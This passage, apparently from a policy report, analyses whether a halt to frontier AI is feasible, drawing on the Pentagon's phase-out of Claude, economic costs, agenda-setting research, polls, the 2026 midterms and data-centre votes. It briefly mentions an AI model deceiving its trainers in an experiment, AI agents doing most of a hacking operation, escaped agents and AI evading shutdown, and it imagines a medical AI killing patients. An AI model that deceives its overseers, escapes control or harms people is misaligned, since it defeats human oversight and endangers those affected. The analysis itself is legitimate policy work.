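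But much of Maven is not frontier AI. Specialised algorithms, trained on millions of labelled images, find the vehicles and buildings. Analysts then use general-purpose models such as Claude to sort through the results, identify potential targets and draft briefings. Without frontier models, analysts would still have the maps and detections but would work through them more slowly.

Elsewhere in the Pentagon, dependence looks shallower. One official said he could do in 20 minutes at home, with his own Claude subscription, what took him four hours on government systems, where he could not build agents or connect a model to his email.

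### How long the Pentagon took to remove Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to stop using a frontier model it relied on. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February, one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to phase Claude out and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for companies from hostile countries. A memo of 6 March allowed exceptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

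People who knew the systems expected the switch to be difficult. Joe Saunders, the head of a security contractor, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel, and others stalled, hoping the dispute would end, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Palantir had built parts of Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so those parts needed attention too.

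In September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models, and all of Maven "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks after his deadline, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. Several people told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Their account is hard to reconcile with the work being almost finished by early September, so the last systems may have been the hardest to change.

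Seven months is less than the contractor predicted, but it is a long time for an organisation whose head had given a direct order. The Pentagon also had replacements from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Michael, who had strong reasons to present the change as a success, said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". The episode therefore shows how long it takes to replace one frontier model with another. If the use of all frontier models were halted, there would be no such replacement, and the staff who went back to Excel are a better guide to what users would experience.

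The dispute suggests that armed forces can still give up a model they rely on. During a war, Hegseth removed one over a disagreement about contract terms, even though many of his own staff considered it the best available. Courts did not stop him, and a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

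Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon should have several. This would make it easier to stop using any one company's model in an emergency, but it would not make a general halt easier. It may make one harder, because people build more of their work around AI when they trust that some model will always be available.

### What a halt would cost now

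| | Halt to training by all companies | Halt to use |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Keep most current revenue, but lose the growth that their share prices and chip contracts assume | Lose nearly all revenue at once and still owe rent on chips |
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Lose orders for training, keep orders for running models | Lose most AI orders and much of the value of their stakes in AI companies |
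| Firms that use AI | Lose little at first | Lose a great deal if they write software with AI, little if they hardly use it |
| US armed forces | Lose little at first, unless a rival state cheats | Analyse intelligence more slowly, possibly during a war |

Investors would bear most of the first losses from a halt to training. The effect on them would resemble a sudden collapse in AI investment, so warnings about such a collapse are a reasonable guide to the cost. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected: share prices would fall, borrowers would struggle to repay their debts, and companies would not receive revenue they had promised one another. Google, for example, owns shares in Anthropic, rents computing power to it and resells its models. If Anthropic stopped training and cut its orders, Google could lose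 money both as an owner and as a supplier.

The economy may become more exposed in 2027. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics expects US growth to be "increasingly reliant on a capex boom", with AI and defence among its drivers, according to *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (dpa-AFX, 2026). Cheaper borrowing might soften a collapse. The National Memo describes a common view, which it doubts, that AI spending caused most of the roughly one-point rise in long-term US interest rates over the past year. If that view is right, rates would fall after a halt to training, which would help housebuilders.

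A halt to training would differ from an ordinary market crash in two ways. Crashes often come when a technology disappoints, but existing models would be as useful after a halt as before it. However, investors would have less reason to hope for a recovery if training were banned for ten years than they have after an ordinary crash.

Markets have already absorbed some large losses. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by more than 11 per cent between early October and 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) links the swings in AI shares to several worries, including the debt that pays for data centres and a possible crackdown on AI by Democrats after the midterms. In the same weeks, prospective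 buyers cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from as much as $2 trillion to about $1.2 trillion, yet its IPO was still the largest in history. But these investors expected training to continue, so their calm is weak evidence of how they would react to a halt.

### How close this is to lock-in

Most users of AI are far from locked in. Most American firms don't use it, most companies in McKinsey's survey could not find an effect on their earnings, and the Pentagon replaced its main frontier model within a year. Stopping use would be painful for programmers and intelligence analysts, and could be dangerous in wartime, but older methods still exist and many people remember them.

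Dependence on AI training is harder to judge, because stopping training would cause financial losses that might spread to people with no interest in AI, through their pensions and their employers' sales. A government willing to spend the money could limit that damage, as governments have done in banking crises.

Neither judgement is likely to stay true for long. The number of large Anthropic customers grew almost eightfold in nine months, and the reported number of Maven users doubled in about the same time. As Maven replaces older systems, the military has fewer alternatives to return to.

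## How could visible capabilities and harms make a halt easier?

The visibility argument assumes that people who see AI's power and its harms will demand a halt, and that politicians will then order one. Political scientists have studied how the public influences lawmaking in this way for half a century. In their accounts, public alarm often leads to law, but much depends on what campaigners and officials did before the alarm began.

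### How attention becomes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why officials take up some subjects and leave others alone for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, often after a disaster or a bad set of figures. In the policy stream, specialists write and revise proposals, whether or not anyone in power is interested. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

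When the three streams meet, large change becomes possible for a short time. Kingdon called this a policy window. Somebody usually has to connect the streams, typically an advocate who has had a proposal ready for years and is waiting for a problem to attach it to. The window may close because attention moves elsewhere, sympathetic officials leave, or politicians have passed something and feel they have dealt with the problem.

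Supporters of a halt have reason to fear that last outcome. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a city's hospitals next month, Congress could quickly pass a law requiring AI companies to report such incidents. A ten-year halt to training would need a legal definition of frontier training, inspectors and probably an agreement with China, so Congress would be tempted to pass the reporting law and move on. But Kingdon also found that success on one subject can open a window for a related one, so a modest law might make a stronger one easier to pass later.

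In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland described disasters as focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest greater harm to come. The public and officials learn of them at almost the same moment, so an industry has little chance to shape the story first. Congress had argued about oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Hurricanes did far more damage but led to less change, because no comparable group of campaigners was ready to use them.

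An event can have this effect without harming anyone. By the autumn of 1957 most Americans were vaguely aware that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb and had tested a long-range missile, but few were much alarmed. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and within a year Congress had approved a large education spending programme. Sputnik made people feel the importance of what they already knew. A striking demonstration of what an AI model can do might have the same effect, though Americans responded to Sputnik by speeding up their own efforts.

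Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) why policy tends to stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. In quiet periods, a small circle of officials, companies and experts controls policy on a subject, protected by the subject's good public image, as with nuclear power in the United States in the 1950s. Once critics had damaged nuclear power's image, they could take the dispute to courts, state governments and other committees of Congress, where the old circle had less influence. Each defeat for the industry brought more bad publicity, which attracted more politicians. Much of the change came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, since American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by then.

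If AI policy behaves similarly, several years without a halt are poor evidence that there will never be one. But sudden change can also favour a technology. A wave of enthusiasm first gave the nuclear industry its protected position.

### Why concern fades

The economist Anthony Downs was less hopeful about public attention. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

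1. Experts know about a problem, but the public takes little interest.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, and they feel confident that society can solve the problem.
3. They learn what a solution would cost, including things they would have to give up.
4. Some lose heart, others feel threatened or bored, and interest declines.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the second stage usually survive.

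Dependence erodes support for a halt in the third stage. Downs observed that many social problems come from arrangements that benefit millions of people, as smog comes from cars. In the week after an AI disaster, voters might support a halt to training without asking what it would cost. A few months later, they would have heard about the cost from pension funds, chip makers and the towns that host data centres. If a halt took years to negotiate, support for it would have to last through this stage.

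Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about most issues, partly because pollution threatened almost everyone and partly because a few rich companies were easy to blame. The AI industry also has rich companies that people could blame. Whether AI seems to threaten almost everyone will depend on the kind of harm it does.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

People do not fear technologies in proportion to the deaths they cause. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reports that college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings followed expected deaths fairly closely, ranked it twentieth and motor vehicles first.

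Slovic found that dread and unfamiliarity explained much of the difference. People dread a risk more when it seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed, and they find it more unfamiliar when it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. The more people dread a hazard, the more they want governments to regulate it strictly. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause more alarm than a train crash that kills dozens, because people take it as a sign of worse to come.

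An AI system that escapes its developers' control would probably score high on both qualities, so it could provoke a much stronger reaction than its death toll would predict. This supports the argument that visible danger makes a halt easier. But a person who has used a chatbot every day for three years may find AI about as familiar as her car. Growing use increases dependence, and by making AI familiar it may also reduce one source of alarm.

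### Eight conditions for an effective warning

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows people a larger danger to come. In August 2026, supporters of an immediate halt to more capable general AI set out eight conditions that such an event would have to meet before governments took effective action:

- It is likely to happen at all.
- It is timely, happening while governments can still prevent the larger danger.
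- It is visceral enough to make an impression on people.
- It is sudden, so that society experiences a single moment and does not adjust by degrees.
- It is unexpected, well outside what people had thought plausible, so that they cannot dismiss it as bad luck.
- People attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly.
- It produces a backlash against developing AI further, and not merely a demand for better protection or more AI.
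- A response is available, in the form of a worked-out policy with well-placed advocates.

Most of this agrees with the older research. Birkland also describes focusing events as sudden and harmful, and the final condition is close to Kingdon's policy stream. Of the points added to that research, attribution and backlash matter most for AI.

People may not blame AI for a disaster even when it is plainly at fault. One campaigner imagines a medical AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The first hospital blames a power cut and the second a faulty update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some people might debate whether the hospitals should have kept those patients alive.

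### A cyberattack on critical infrastructure

The list was tested on pandemics, several military uses of AI, and cyberattacks on essential services such as water, power and fuel. The cyberattacks are a useful case because similar attacks have already happened.

An AI-assisted attack on such a service is fairly likely. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 without capable AI agents. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted an operation in which an agent built on Claude Code had done most of the hacking, and hackers later used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies. But AI companies can give defenders early access to new models to repair weaknesses first. Criminals may also decide that attacking a power grid is a poor way to earn money, since ransoms are unreliable and such attacks draw close attention from the authorities. There seems to be less doubt that an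 attack would come in time, because the tools already exist and it could easily happen before AI reaches the capabilities that supporters of a halt fear most.

An attack that interrupted an essential service would be visceral almost by definition, but disruption to daily life would matter more than technical damage. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, led to panic buying and queues at petrol stations, even though the attackers never reached the pipeline's control systems. The attacks that caused blackouts in Ukraine were more sophisticated, but the blackouts lasted only hours and made little impression outside the security profession.

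Suddenness and surprise are harder conditions to meet. People have read about cyberattacks for decades and seen them in films, so another one would change few minds unless the damage was exceptional or an AI did something nobody had thought it could do. If attacks get slightly worse each year, none may stand out. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and investigators had not confirmed whether AI played a part.

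A cyberattack should be easier to attribute to AI than a pandemic, whose origin scientists may never establish. Hackers will almost certainly use AI in the next serious attack, and they may leave signs of it, such as code that changes faster than a person could type. An AI company might also find the evidence in its own records, as Anthropic did.

Backlash is the weakest part of the argument that visible harms would make a halt easier. AI also helps defenders, so the obvious response to an attack is to buy more AI. If a hostile state were responsible, the public would direct its anger at that state, and the government would have a wider crisis to deal with. The compilers accept that repeated and severe disruption might eventually persuade people that AI-assisted defence does not work.

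They do not assess the last condition for each case, because a policy's readiness depends on the people preparing it. They conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, and that governments should not wait for one.

This conclusion suits people who already want an immediate halt, but the reasoning behind it is mostly sound for a single event. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of meeting each of seven conditions independently, its chance of meeting all seven is only about 8 per cent (0.7⁷). But over ten such events, the chance that at least one meets all seven rises to about 58 per cent. The true figure could be lower, since each failure makes the next event less surprising, or higher, since several partial successes might add up to a change of policy. The compilers mention the second possibility.

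They also leave for later work two important cases that the visibility argument relies on heavily, job losses and AI systems that escape human control. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was hard to blame entirely on a human enemy. It helped cause the alarm of September 2026 even though it did not interrupt any service that most people use.

### When each step looks normal

People often judge a new development by comparing it with the previous one. If each step is small, they may accept a situation that would have horrified them if it had arrived all at once. Writers on AI risk call this "frog boiling", after the story of a frog that fails to notice the water slowly heating up.

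Newspapers have mostly reported the use of armed robots in Ukraine as news about the defence industry, although film audiences twenty years ago would have recognised it as the opening of a story about killer robots. By 2024 small drones were hunting individual soldiers there. Russian soldiers later surrendered to machines during assaults that involved no Ukrainian infantry, and in April 2026 Ukraine captured a position with unmanned vehicles alone. Its defence ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of that year.

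Software has passed similar markers. For decades, many people thought it would be momentous if a computer could pass for a human in conversation, as in the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. When AI models began to do so, experts argued about whether the tests had followed the proper rules, and the public got used to talking to machines. Researchers had also treated evidence that a model would deceive its trainers as a reason to stop, but when an experiment at Anthropic produced such evidence, they disagreed about what it meant.

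Such disagreements are sometimes justified, because a result can look like the feared one and still be less serious. But they show why it helps to decide in advance what would count as a warning. Officials could, for instance, agree now on which test results would lead them to halt a model's training. They would then compare each new model with a fixed standard, which would make it harder to treat last year's model as normal.

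Habituation may not last. A harm that grows slowly can still become intolerable, especially if its victims can vote, and a large jump in capability may interrupt habituation. Some people also habituate less than others. A translator who loses her work to AI over five years may adjust her expectations every year and still be furious at the end.

### Leaders who fear for their own lives

According to an opposing theory, also published in August 2026, no disaster is necessary. Its evidence is that concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026, without a mass-casualty event. On this view, the public mainly lacks attention and understanding, and campaigners can supply both.

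The theory's central claim is that people compare AI with the wrong risks. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a reactor accident like Chernobyl before acting, because their own lives were rarely at stake. A single AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including them. Leaders who understood this would treat AI like the threat of war with a rival power, which states prepare for in advance. Governments also grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

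Some readers agreed that public opinion could change quickly. Another objected that most people form such beliefs emotionally and learn little from abstract predictions, so they would need something visceral to change their minds. He thought fiction could work, such as a detailed scenario, a film or perhaps a video game. If he is right, campaigners could produce some of the effect of a disaster without waiting for one.

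The nuclear comparison supports only half of the theory, because leaders can take a danger extremely seriously without stopping the work that creates it. Governments understood the weapon early, and their first response was to build it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on the terms.

The theory also assumes that people who study the danger will come to believe in it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested something close to that assumption.

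### How far disasters would move the sceptics

In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

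The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so ignorance of them does not explain the gap. This counts against the idea that attention and understanding are enough to persuade people, though superforecasters may be harder to persuade than politicians.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how the estimates would change if certain events happened by 2030. One question described two disasters caused by AI. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage.

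| If this happened by 2030 | Sceptics' median estimate | Worried group's median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two escalating disasters (in-depth forecast) | 1.3% | 17% |
| Two escalating disasters (ten-minute forecast) | 0.32% | 37% |
| One disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage (ten-minute forecast) | 0.25% | 32% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown (in-depth forecast) | 1% | 25% |

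Even after two disasters, the median sceptic would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at only about 1.3 per cent, but that is up from a starting estimate of 0.1 per cent. The increase multiplies the odds by about 13, and evidence of that strength would take a person who began at 25 per cent to about 81 per cent. The definition of a disaster also included expensive accidents in which nobody died, which may have kept the estimates down.

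Without escalating disasters, the worried group's median estimate was about 23 per cent in both versions of the question. With such disasters, the estimate was lower in the in-depth forecast and higher in the ten-minute forecast. Either change could be reasonable, because a disaster would be evidence that AI is dangerous but might also prompt governments to control it. With only 11 people in each group, the difference could also be chance.

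The study measured belief in a catastrophe, which is different from support for a halt. Voters might want to stop AI after it killed 100,000 people, whatever they thought about extinction. Some of the sceptics considered a 1 per cent risk high, and one wrote that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity the same way as to a 25 per cent chance. Both groups thought an enforced international pause of at least six months was unlikely by 2030. The median sceptic put the chance at 3 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 5 per cent.

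## Has public alarm about AI become political will?

Polls often don't distinguish between disliking AI, ranking it among the most important issues, and being willing to give something up to slow it. In late 2026 most Americans dislike AI, but few choose a candidate mainly because of it, and the major autumn polls show little about what Americans would give up to slow it.

### Dislike

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, questioned 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). "Too fast" was the answer of 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too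 fast*). But the question doesn't measure support for a halt, because someone who would be satisfied with a six-week delay and someone who wants a ten-year ban on training would both answer "too fast".

ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. Fifty-seven per cent called AI bad for society, yet 50 per cent called it good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two shares total 107 per cent, so at least 7 per cent of respondents must hold both opinions.

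Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, may be one of them. She told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and tests but is deeply concerned about its effects on children. If she alone gave up AI, her work would become harder and AI would develop just as quickly, so she can sensibly keep using it while wanting the government to restrain it.

People like Stewart depend on existing services, so they have more reason to oppose a halt on using AI than a halt on training it. Households might resist even a halt on use less than one would expect from the 50 per cent figure, because only 3 per cent called AI extremely good for them, while 15 per cent called it extremely bad.

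In the same poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 per cent of human extinction. A government could try to reduce the most widely feared harms with better security or help for workers, without halting AI development.

Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then levelled off, although AI kept improving enormously. In 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was 38 per cent in 2022, rose to 52 per cent in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. This fits the idea that people get used to gradual progress, but the series ends before the cyberattacks and escaped agents of 2026.

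Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, which did not include China, half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans. South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI needs, so its government would matter to any agreement on hardware.

### Importance

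The 3 November midterm elections produced two very different measures of how much voters care about AI. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican pollster Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option", accounting for 1 per cent of what drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in exit polls, more than half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor (CBS News, 2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*).

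Both can be true, because a voter may have five major factors but only one main reason for her choice. An Ohio voter, for example, might vote against a senator chiefly because of the economy and also hold his support for data centres against him. The exit polls can't show how many people would have put AI first. NBC's listed six options for the most important issue facing the country, and AI was not among them. Thirty-nine per cent chose the economy and 33 per cent the state of democracy, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026).

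An issue that decides few votes can still be safe for politicians to act on. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A member of Congress therefore risks little with most voters by voting to regulate AI, but she also risks little by doing nothing unless her opponent makes an issue of it.

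Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns, and both defeated Republican incumbents. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most of that victory should not be credited to AI, because in the NBC exit poll 63 per cent of voters disapproved of President Trump's performance and 75 per cent thought the economy was doing badly or not very well.

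Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports some sign that opposition to data centres had a separate effect on support for Democrats. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation, and some voters may have turned against data centres because the president praised them.

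### Campaign money

Two networks of political groups fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules and spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which receives money from Amodei and Anthropic, wants stricter oversight and spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

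Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so competitive races are a better test of the industry's spending. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. The tally doesn't separate AI money from cryptocurrency money, and a national swing to the Democrats would have defeated many of those candidates whoever paid for their advertisements.

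Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the contest then mobilised people who worry about AI safety, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected.

Neither network campaigned for a halt. NDTV Profit describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI", and Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Voters who chose a Public First candidate were at most supporting regulation.

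Even so, the results may have weakened the industry's influence over Congress. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be much more frightened of angry voters than of pro-AI spending. But the industry doesn't have to win many elections to block legislation. A bill must pass the House and Senate and usually needs the president's signature, so opponents have several chances to stop it, and access to a few well-placed members may be enough.

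### What Congress has done

The outgoing Republican Congress passed no law restricting AI development. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only step Congress could plausibly have taken before the election was a weak measure on electricity costs, even in late September, after the attack on Hugging Face and weeks of public warnings. That month's alarm led to speeches and a voluntary accord at the White House, but no federal law.

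Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, named protection from higher electricity bills as a priority, and other Democrats plan legislation on independent testing and companies' liability for harm (Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026)). In late November the New York Times reported that interest in regulation was growing in both parties, including proposals to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement (Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*).

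The Ban Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Its main supporters are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide who could work on advanced AI, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Companies would have to suspend advanced work until the department set safety requirements. The bill would also permanently ban "superintelligence", AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. Sanders intends to bring it back in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

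| Proposal | Main requirements | What it would halt |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan is revising it | Reports of safety incidents; disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models | Nothing |
| Amodei's outline of 30 November | Risk assessments, independent tests, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor | Release of models that fail the tests |
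| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Human involvement in building new models | One way of developing frontier AI |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Permits for advanced work, with prison for the worst offenders | Advanced development until safety rules exist, and superintelligence permanently |

Only the last of these comes close to halting training, and Wilkins doubts that moderate Democrats will support it. When Amodei published his outline, Casar replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

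Trump opposes mandatory rules because he thinks they would help China to overtake the United States. To override his veto, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which means at least four Republicans. Sanders hopes to persuade Trump, who, he told NPR, "changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

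Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that must pass every year. In November, House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. But those restrictions would slow Chinese developers, not American ones.

Some of the obstacles are in Congress itself. Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' authority. Senator Chris Van Hollen compares the Senate's pace to a glacier's.

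The new majority may matter most if something goes badly wrong. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Until then, committee chairs can question executives under oath and work on bills, which in Kingdon's terms would prepare the policy stream for a window that has not yet opened. If those bills are about testing and liability, though, the laws passed after a crisis probably will be too.

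### Data centres

Local voters have gone further than Congress. In April 2026, Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to restrict future data centres, in the first referendum of its kind (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, Monterey Park in California banned them by 86 to 14 per cent, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). In November, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

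Krueger reads these votes as a demand for a pause on AI itself. The August survey gives this reading limited support. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Thirteen per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Many opponents would presumably object just as strongly to a noisy factory that used as much water.

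But voters connect the two subjects. CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When he explained that data centres support services such as Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine. These voters seem content with the technology they have and see little reason to accept data centres to get more of it, so a halt to training could suit them.

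Local bans on data centres do little to restrain frontier AI until they become very common, and then they could restrain it suddenly. Suppose a company needs ten sites and a hundred towns would be suitable. If 40 towns refuse, the company still has 60 to choose from and loses only some time and money. If 95 refuse, it can build at most five of its ten data centres.

For now, construction can mostly move elsewhere. The Port Washington measure restricts future projects, and the developer in Monterey Park had already withdrawn in March, according to Governing. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, notes that parts of the country want the investment. Companies could also build abroad, though Trump has threatened to penalise those that do. If they did, a later American halt might be harder to enforce, because inspectors would need other governments' cooperation.

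In August 2026 Texas, one of the centres of the building boom, paused grid approvals for data centres. State decisions like this are harder to avoid than local ones because a developer cannot just move to the next county, though it might generate its own power or go to another state. Democrats will hold 30 governorships from January, and politicians in both parties have become warier of data centres. Mamo points to Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who both grew more sceptical as the election approached.

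If enough states acted together, companies would have to divide scarce computing power between training new models and serving customers, and they might cut either. The shortage would slow frontier AI without anyone deciding which activity to stop. Hospitals and small firms could pay more for AI while the laboratories kept training.

Local opposition could also make a late halt easier. Each project that opponents prevent rather than relocate leaves fewer owners and lenders with a reason to resist a halt.

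### What people would pay

Downs expected public support for solving a problem to shrink once people learned what they would have to give up. A survey experiment could test this for AI. Researchers would ask one random group whether they supported a ten-year halt to training, and ask another the same question after telling them that a halt might cut the value of their pensions by, say, 5 per cent. A fair version would also tell a third group about the dangers of continuing. The headline questions in the autumn polls did not mention what people might lose if AI slowed down, so they cannot show whether support would shrink.

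The AP-NORC poll shows that people want things that may conflict. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a majority said the same about growing the economy. About half gave that much importance to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents didn't have to choose between these goals, so the poll can't show which the many people who want both human control and growth would put first if a halt caused a recession.

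The votes on data centres are better evidence, because they have consequences. Earlier CBS polling found that more people thought data centres would be good for local tax revenue than bad. Large majorities still opposed having one nearby. So people will give up some money to keep AI's infrastructure away from their homes. But they also expect to avoid noise and higher electricity bills, so they may gain more than they lose. A halt to training would offer them no such local benefit, and people who have never lived near a data centre would lose from it too.

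Politicians have faced a small version of those costs. Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, two days after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. Supporters of the strictest bills held their position. Within a week, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development "on day one", and on 30 November Casar repeated his demand for a ban. But they had just won an election, and the losses had fallen mainly on shareholders. A few days of falling share prices put much less pressure on Congress than months of rising unemployment would.

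## Does visible AI power lead states to race rather than hold back?

Voters who see what a new AI model can do may want the government to stop the next one. A president who sees the same model also has to consider what a rival state could do with it. He has a reason to halt the technology if he concludes that it is dangerous, but he also has a reason to hurry if he concludes that whoever has it first will dominate everyone else.

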